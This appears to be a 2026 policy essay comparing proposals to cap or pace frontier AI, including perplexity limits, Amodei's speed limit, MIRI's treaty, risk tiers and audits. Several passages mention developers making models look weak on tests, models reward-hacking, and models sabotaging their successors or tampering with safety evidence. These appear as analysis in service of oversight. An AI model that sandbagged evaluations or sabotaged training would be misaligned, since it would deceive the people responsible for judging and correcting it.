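### How perplexity works

Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

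perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the average is over all tokens in the test text. Researchers call the average itself the loss, or log-perplexity.

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, the values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, the loss, is 0.92, which gives a perplexity of 2.52. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice between two and a half equally likely tokens at each step. A loss of 1.00 gives a perplexity of 2.72, and a loss of 0.95 gives 2.59.

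Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. At a loss of 1.00, a compressed file needs about 1.44 bits per token, so a million tokens would fit into 180 kilobytes. At a loss of 0.95, they would fit into 171 kilobytes. To compress better, a model has to find more of the regularities in the text, and Pachocki thinks most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that this process creates.

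OpenAI runs the test on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data so that models cannot have memorized it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the losses that Pachocki published, shown here with the matching perplexities:

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
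| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The loss has recently started to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

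Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text.

A more efficient training method can bring a model under a cap on training compute without making it less capable. A limit based on perplexity would still apply to that model, because its perplexity would be the same as before. This advantage is useful now because more efficient methods seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

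### Comparing scores between labs

A model's loss means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. Code is repetitive and follows strict rules, so a model will usually get a much lower loss on code than on poetry. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, and one company's code may be more predictable than the other's.

A model's loss and perplexity also depend on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the values of −ln p add up to 1,000 for each. One model splits the file into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 1.00 and its perplexity is 2.72. The other uses longer tokens and splits it into 800, so its loss is 1.25 and its perplexity is 3.49. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

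This may affect even OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, so an uncorrected curve would probably understate progress at that point.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. The dataset would have to stay secret so that models couldn't learn it. Without a shared dataset, the same limit of 0.70 would mean something different at each company.

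### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

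The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
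| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed on a limit of 0.89, it would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Losses for the Claude models are on Anthropic's scale and losses for the other four models are on OpenAI's, so they can only be meaningfully compared within each group.

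Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can shift its score by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". The warning is worth taking seriously partly because a model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them by cheating.

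OpenAI's history supports the first and third objections. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A cap on perplexity would recreate those conditions, under which OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index between GPT-4o and o3. Pretraining has mattered more since GPT-5.3, so a cap would still slow progress, but there is no good reason to expect progress to stop.

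Pachocki had conceded much of this in advance. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that he named himself:

- Labs' scores are hard to compare.
- A given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

He also proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements", which narrows his disagreement with Kaplan. Pachocki still wants a limit, and told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 7 December, "We must establish a stopping point."

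According to oaoage, Kaplan's alternative is to combine measures of overall ability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These qualities are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to measure. METR had difficulty estimating the acceleration at Anthropic, which shows how much two careful readers of the same data can differ.

Neither company has explained how to turn perplexity into a limit "relative to people", the phrase Altman and Brockman use in their first principle. Perplexity does not compare a model's ability with a person's. Setting such a limit would require knowing which abilities appear at each level of perplexity, and so far developers have learned this only after training the model.

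### Gaming the score and storing up progress

Developers may be tempted to make a model look weak on most tests of dangerous ability, and perplexity has the same problem. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text.

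A milder form of the trick also works. A developer could take a model whose loss would otherwise be 0.70 and train it to give a probability of 10^-20 to one harmless token that makes up 1% of the test text. Each time that token appears, −ln p is about 46, which adds 0.46 to the average loss. The reported loss is then about 1.15, worse than GPT-3.5's, though the model is just as useful on everything else.

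An auditor who looked at the loss on each token would notice this immediately. It is harder to judge a company that changes its tokenizer or trains models to predict several tokens at a time, because it might have good technical reasons for a change that also raises the score. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain a model briefly to recover any ability the company has hidden.

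Their larger worry is "overhang". Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them in the largest models. If training efficiency tripled each year, after two years a lab that broke the agreement could train a model as though it had nine times the compute, and could soon come close to the capability it would have reached without a cap. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic raised a similar objection.

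Larsen and colleagues still support the perplexity cap, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. A delay is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time did good, and labs could lift the cap gradually to avoid a sudden jump. They would much prefer to limit progress in pretraining methods as well. They also think it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. If so, a cap on perplexity alone might cause only a very short delay.

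### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He had already called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, in September's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes that safe development is possible.

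The speed limit would impose a delay instead of a cap on ability. After a company trains a model that advances the frontier, it would have to wait before using that model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

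In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that Claude is six generations away from the critical point for runaway self-improvement. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks. Under the legal version, the six waits would add 12 to 18 months, which is a serious delay, but no law requires it yet.

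Unless another rule prevents it, the company can use the model for AI research once the waiting period after training is over, regardless of what its staff or outside evaluators have learned about the model. The wait does guarantee some time to examine the model. Compliance is also much easier to verify than a claim about the model's ability, because an evaluator with access to the company's systems can see when training ended and what staff used the model for.

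Amodei's plan is more developed than OpenAI's on who does the checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Amodei says evaluators have already started work.

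### Bans and treaty caps

Others want a ceiling imposed from outside the companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized the Statement on Superintelligence, whose early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it.

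A company would find it much harder to declare those conditions met than to declare its safeguards "sufficient". The prohibition would be difficult to enforce as written, since the statement specifies no test and no inspector. The scales that compare AI with human ability already place today's systems at different levels, and nobody can test a model for superintelligence before training it.

Drafters of treaties therefore tend to limit compute instead, which inspectors can check in advance. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors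 would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without risking catastrophe.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would ban the hypothetical hacking model Harrier, which needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP and falls below both the European and the Californian thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's Tier 4, also a compute cap that stays until countries lift it, starts at 10^27 FLOP and would allow Harrier. The two caps differ by a factor of a thousand, although the organizations behind them share most of their fears about superintelligence.

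MIRI's draft deals with two of the objections to a perplexity limit. Its separate cap on further training would stop labs from moving their effort into reinforcement learning, and its ban on research that leads towards superintelligence would reduce the overhang. But the agreement would be far more intrusive, because governments would have to police what scientists study as well as how many chips they use.

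| Proposal | What it limits or measures | Who verifies | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Not specified | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, not yet defined |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new frontier model for AI research | Embedded evaluators, under his wider plan | The end of the wait: 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 in the proposed law |
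| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence, with no test named | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training compute and dangerous research | Inspectors who track chips and their use | A finding that development can proceed without catastrophic risk |

A limit that only American companies observed would also be weak because other developers could reach the same level within about half a year and would have no obligation to stop there. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the leaders by roughly four to seven months on the Epoch index. Amodei's September plan therefore included coordination with China on safety, while keeping American export controls on chips. The same month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

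## Whether the highest tier needs rules of its own

Ceilings, licences and compulsory audits all place burdens on a few AI systems that the rest escape. That needs a justification, because existing law already gives people some protection against dangerous products. Makers must take reasonable care, regulators can order recalls, and injured people can sue. Supporters of separate rules have four main arguments for going further:

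| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Recalls and lawsuits work only if society can recover from the first failure. The most capable systems could cause harm from which it could not. | These systems need rules that apply before any harm occurs. |
| Harm before release | Product rules start when a product reaches customers. A thief, an employee or the model itself could cause a catastrophe earlier. | Rules should start during development. |
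| Rivals | Strong safeguards cost time and money. If one developer bears that cost alone, less careful ones take the lead. | The same rules should bind every leading developer. |
| Proportion | Audits and strong security are expensive. Only a few systems could cause a catastrophe. | Heavy duties should apply only to those few. |

### Harm that nobody can undo

When a car has faulty brakes, some drivers have accidents, the maker recalls the car, and engineers improve the next one. An engineered pandemic might not leave a chance to correct the mistake, and nobody can recall published model weights. A model could also sabotage the training of its successor. Anthropic considers such sabotage irreversible mainly if it goes unnoticed, presumably because the company could otherwise retrain the successor.

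Lawsuits are a weak deterrent against harm on this scale. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he denies that liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

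Sceptics reply that nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and that a merely possible disaster could justify restricting almost anything. But a precaution can be worthwhile before the first disaster if the probability is high enough. Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons imply a risk of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade if ten hostile groups are interested. If an attack killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 to 400,000 deaths per decade. Even the low figure justifies some precautions, but the range is too wide to help legislators much in deciding how strict to be.

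### Harm before release

A company's most capable model is often not yet available to the public, but thieves could still copy its weights, and the company's staff may already rely on it. Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that a misaligned model would be more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than outside it. A model used internally might influence how the company trains the next one, or tamper with the evidence about whether it is safe. Two of the most serious incidents so far, the break-in at Hugging Face and Mythos 5's attack on a public software project, happened during tests and involved no customers.

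The main objection is that companies have strong reasons to guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that theft and hacking are already crimes. Inspectors inside a laboratory would also create another way for secrets to leak. However, a company that loses its weights loses revenue, while the public suffers whatever the thieves do with the model. Companies will therefore tend to buy less security than the public needs. Anthropic, for example, recommends more security against novel weapons than it promises.

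The worry about leaks is more serious, but it is a reason to vet inspectors carefully and limit their number rather than to have none. California already requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

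### Rivals that do not hold back

Anthropic gave this argument as its reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. It wrote that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Suppose strong security takes a year to build, and the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If only the leader pauses for that year, it ends up nine months behind, whereas if both pause, it keeps its three-month lead.

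Any company can use this argument to excuse almost anything, since it can always point to a rival. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but think a pause could have been a credible warning that pushed others to act. They also thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required.

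Since then, companies have shown that they can hold back on their own to some extent. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Constantin also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

These pauses lasted weeks, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the argument, that a company can bear a short delay alone but safeguards that take a year or more probably need common rules, which would have to come from governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is very critical of Amodei but agrees that a race between a few unregulated companies is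 likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

### Sparing everyone else

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) argues that a technically correct definition of "frontier" matters less than a policy that covers the most worrying abilities without holding back development. A start-up that sells a homework assistant should not have to pay for defences against foreign spies. The federal law proposed in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also reserve its testing and reporting duties for frontier developers, and would leave matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

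Many harms come from systems below the highest tier. Sexton lists scams, deepfakes and discrimination, and notes that rules for models may not cover the "agentic" software that lets a model control a computer. A tier defined by a fixed compute threshold also won't stay small. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

The usual answer is that heavy duties for the highest tier can coexist with other laws that cover lower tiers. The Take It Down Act, for example, punishes people who distribute intimate images without consent, whichever tool they used. This answers the first problem well, but the second requires legislators to keep updating the threshold. The argument from proportion is more limited than the others because it shows only that heavy duties should be narrow if they exist, and gives no reason to have them.

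### The Oxford proposal for risk tiers

All four arguments can go wrong if legislators judge danger by capability alone, because harm also depends on users and safeguards. This is the argument for using risk tiers. Caputo and colleagues based their proposal for these tiers on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

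Under one proposal, each tier would cover a range of expected harm, stated as an X% chance of Y harm, with safeguards chosen in advance. The tiers might be called "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In one of the proposal's examples, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm are both unacceptable.

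The proposal's "risk budget" would let companies choose their own safeguards. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per year of enabling a $10 billion cyberattack. The expected loss is $400 million a year, and the limit for the "acceptable" tier is $100 million. A filter would halve the chance of an attack, and vetting users would cut it by 60%. Neither is enough alone, but together they would bring the chance down to 0.8% and the expected loss to $80 million, if they work independently. The company could also use any cheaper combination that met the limit.

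Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer to allow for measurement error. If the estimate of $80 million could be wrong by a factor of two, the real figure might be $160 million, so the model would stay in the higher tier. Buffers would be larger in the more dangerous tiers. A regulator could also require certain safeguards, such as protection against theft of the weights, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues suggest that this might be better while the science is immature or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

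A company would place a model in a tier before training, using a forecast based on its compute, data and design. It would check that forecast with tests during and after training. It would also reassess the model after release if something important changed, such as if someone discovered a new jailbreak or a skilled hostile group appeared. A model could therefore move to a higher tier without itself changing. Governments would have to supply some of the information, since they know more about hostile groups than companies do.

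This approach suits cyberattacks best. Small attacks will probably come before large ones, and existing reporting systems will record many of them, so forecasters can correct their estimates. Where numbers are too uncertain, the proposal uses scenarios instead. A system belongs in the highest tier if a harmful scenario could happen in full, and in a lower tier if only parts of it could happen. The proposal uses capability tiers only for risks that do not suit scenarios either.

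That order creates a difficulty for the highest tier. Caputo and colleagues say the severity of a loss of control is hard to estimate, and estimates for novel weapons are not much more reliable. Risk tiers therefore work least well for the dangers that companies place at the top of their frameworks. Caputo and colleagues also concede that if attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable system may be unacceptable whatever safeguards its developer adds. In that case, a capability tier and a risk tier would lead to the same decision.

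Insurers may be able to produce better estimates. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would at least not be assessing AI models that they sell. They would probably be better at estimating the cost of a disaster than its probability, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

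The proposal would leave the choice of acceptable risk to governments and public debate. According to the proposal, companies will face especially severe pressure to cut corners on the top systems, which also pose the most risk. This is a good reason for separate oversight of those systems even if their tier depends on risk.

### What a few months are worth

Other developers soon catch up, so restricting a model only delays wider access to similar capabilities. The best open-weight models have been roughly four to seven months behind the leading models. The value of that delay depends on what people can do in the meantime.

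Early access to a strong model can help defenders a lot against hacking. Suppose important software contains 10,000 serious flaws, and defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month with early access, compared with 3% without it. After six months, about 3,800 flaws would remain with early access and 8,300 without it. Defenders could get a similar head start with each new generation of models, as long as attackers still get comparable models later and nobody steals the weights.

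A delay helps less against biological weapons. Governments could use the months to improve disease surveillance or stockpile protective equipment, but much of that work takes years. If they do nothing, the delay only postpones the danger.

Developers can also use a delay to make their own models safer. Anthropic says it will spend its six weeks protecting the next model's weights and improving its alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. According to Constantin, it has also repaired over 18,000 internal security flaws, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were. Amodei wrote in September that "we must make wise use of the time we gain." A rule for the highest tier should therefore specify what developers and governments must do during the delay.

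### Preparing society first

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favor putting more effort into institutional reform and resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, neither aligning models nor limiting their spread will be enough.

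Their view builds on the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a superintelligent species. The three authors want institutions to change instead of only defending existing arrangements. In medicine, for example, slow clinical trials limit how quickly AI can produce new treatments, so they ask how to speed up drug testing.

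They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, though a commitment is not yet a working defence. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) found that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks. This supports the call for resilience, but it also suggests that organizations' slowness will not always protect society, because some of them adopt AI before they know how to use it safely.

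Resilience works against any model, including a stolen one or one from a developer that ignores the rules. It works best when early failures are small enough to learn from, which is much more likely with cyberattacks than with a pandemic. Resilience takes time to build, and restrictions on the newest models can provide some of that time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can be valuable, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

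### Staying just below the line

Any sharp threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose crossing one adds duties that cost $60 million. A developer whose next improvement would earn $40 million has a reason to leave it out, or to run weaker tests and report that the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's old policy gave it a similar incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold.

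Sometimes a rule is meant to encourage developers to stay below its threshold. A developer that removes dangerous biology from a model's training data to avoid a weapons threshold has made the model safer. The incentive to stay below a threshold does harm when the threshold measures only a proxy, such as compute or revenue, or when a developer can change the test result without changing the model.

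Legislators can reduce the incentive by adding duties gradually. If there were six steps of $10 million each instead of one of $60 million, the developer would make the $40 million improvement, provided it crossed no more than three steps. In February 2026, Anthropic set a non-binding goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with rules that become stricter as risk increases. More steps also create more boundaries to argue about, so a ladder needs tests precise enough to distinguish neighbouring levels.

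### Power for those who get access

Restricting a model also gives an advantage to whoever can use it. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organizations, which could repair their software with a tool their competitors lacked. The US order of June 2026 excluded all foreign nationals, even those on Anthropic's staff. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* treats that episode as a sign that AI is advancing much faster than the institutions that govern it. A secret threshold makes the problem worse, because those excluded cannot tell how to qualify for access.

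Developers should publish the criteria for access, let applicants appeal, and admit defenders from many countries and industries, so that public hospitals and small software projects do not have to depend on a developer's goodwill. This is a better solution than unrestricted release if release would give criminals the same abilities.

These measures do not limit the developer, which always has access to its own models. For automated AI research, this may be the most serious form of concentration of power, because a company could withhold a model from everyone else while using it to build a better one. A ban that covered only public release would increase that advantage. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt internal controls strong enough to restrain even a company's chief executive, but the recommendation is not a promise to adopt them itself. Karpf objects to trusting Amodei with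 so much power, particularly when his company is ahead of its competitors.

### Which remedies help most

Warning levels below the main threshold, like those proposed between CB-1 and CB-2, would also make the increase in duties more gradual. Some false alarms are acceptable if the duties at the first level are light, such as more frequent tests and a report to the regulator.

The kind of safety argument that Anthropic's policy now calls for can cover things that no single test measures, such as how staff use a model. This requirement is also harder to meet by manipulating one score. But a developer has a strong incentive to find its own argument convincing, so someone outside the company has to judge it.

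Outside audits are probably the most important remedy, because the others depend on honest evidence. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, including internal models, computing hardware and how managers make decisions. Auditors' conclusions would expire when conditions changed. A company that pays its auditor can still choose a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues also want a public-interest body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Anthropic's proposed law would rate evaluators and assign them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

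Even a good auditor cannot decide how much risk the public should accept. Someone has to set that limit first.

### What depends on a disputed forecast

People disagree most about whether AI will soon automate its own research and improve very rapidly. METR found that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

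Neither the argument from proportion nor most of the argument about harm before release depends on this forecast. Current models can already help attackers, so their weights are worth protecting however fast AI improves. The danger that a model will sabotage its successors depends more on the forecast, because that danger grows as companies hand over more of their research to AI.

The argument from irreversible harm depends only partly on the forecast of rapid self-improvement. A pandemic could cause irreversible harm without superintelligence, and the main uncertainty there is how much models help people make weapons. A permanent loss of human control is much more plausible if AI improves itself rapidly. The argument about rivals is also stronger if progress feeds on itself, because a company that falls six months behind may never catch up. If progress is steadier, a company with the same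 delay would lose customers and revenue, which is still a reason for common rules but a weaker one.

Both sides support some of the same rules. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) describes where his camp agrees with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario involves very rapid AI self-improvement. Both want transparency from developers, independent audits, governments that can track AI progress, and no unmonitored self-improvement. Legislators can adopt these measures without deciding whose forecast is right.

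A long-lasting ceiling would delay useful medicines and other benefits along with the dangers. People who expect runaway progress within a few years may think that worthwhile. The ceiling is much harder to justify to people who expect gradual change, because they would be giving up real benefits to prevent something they consider unlikely.
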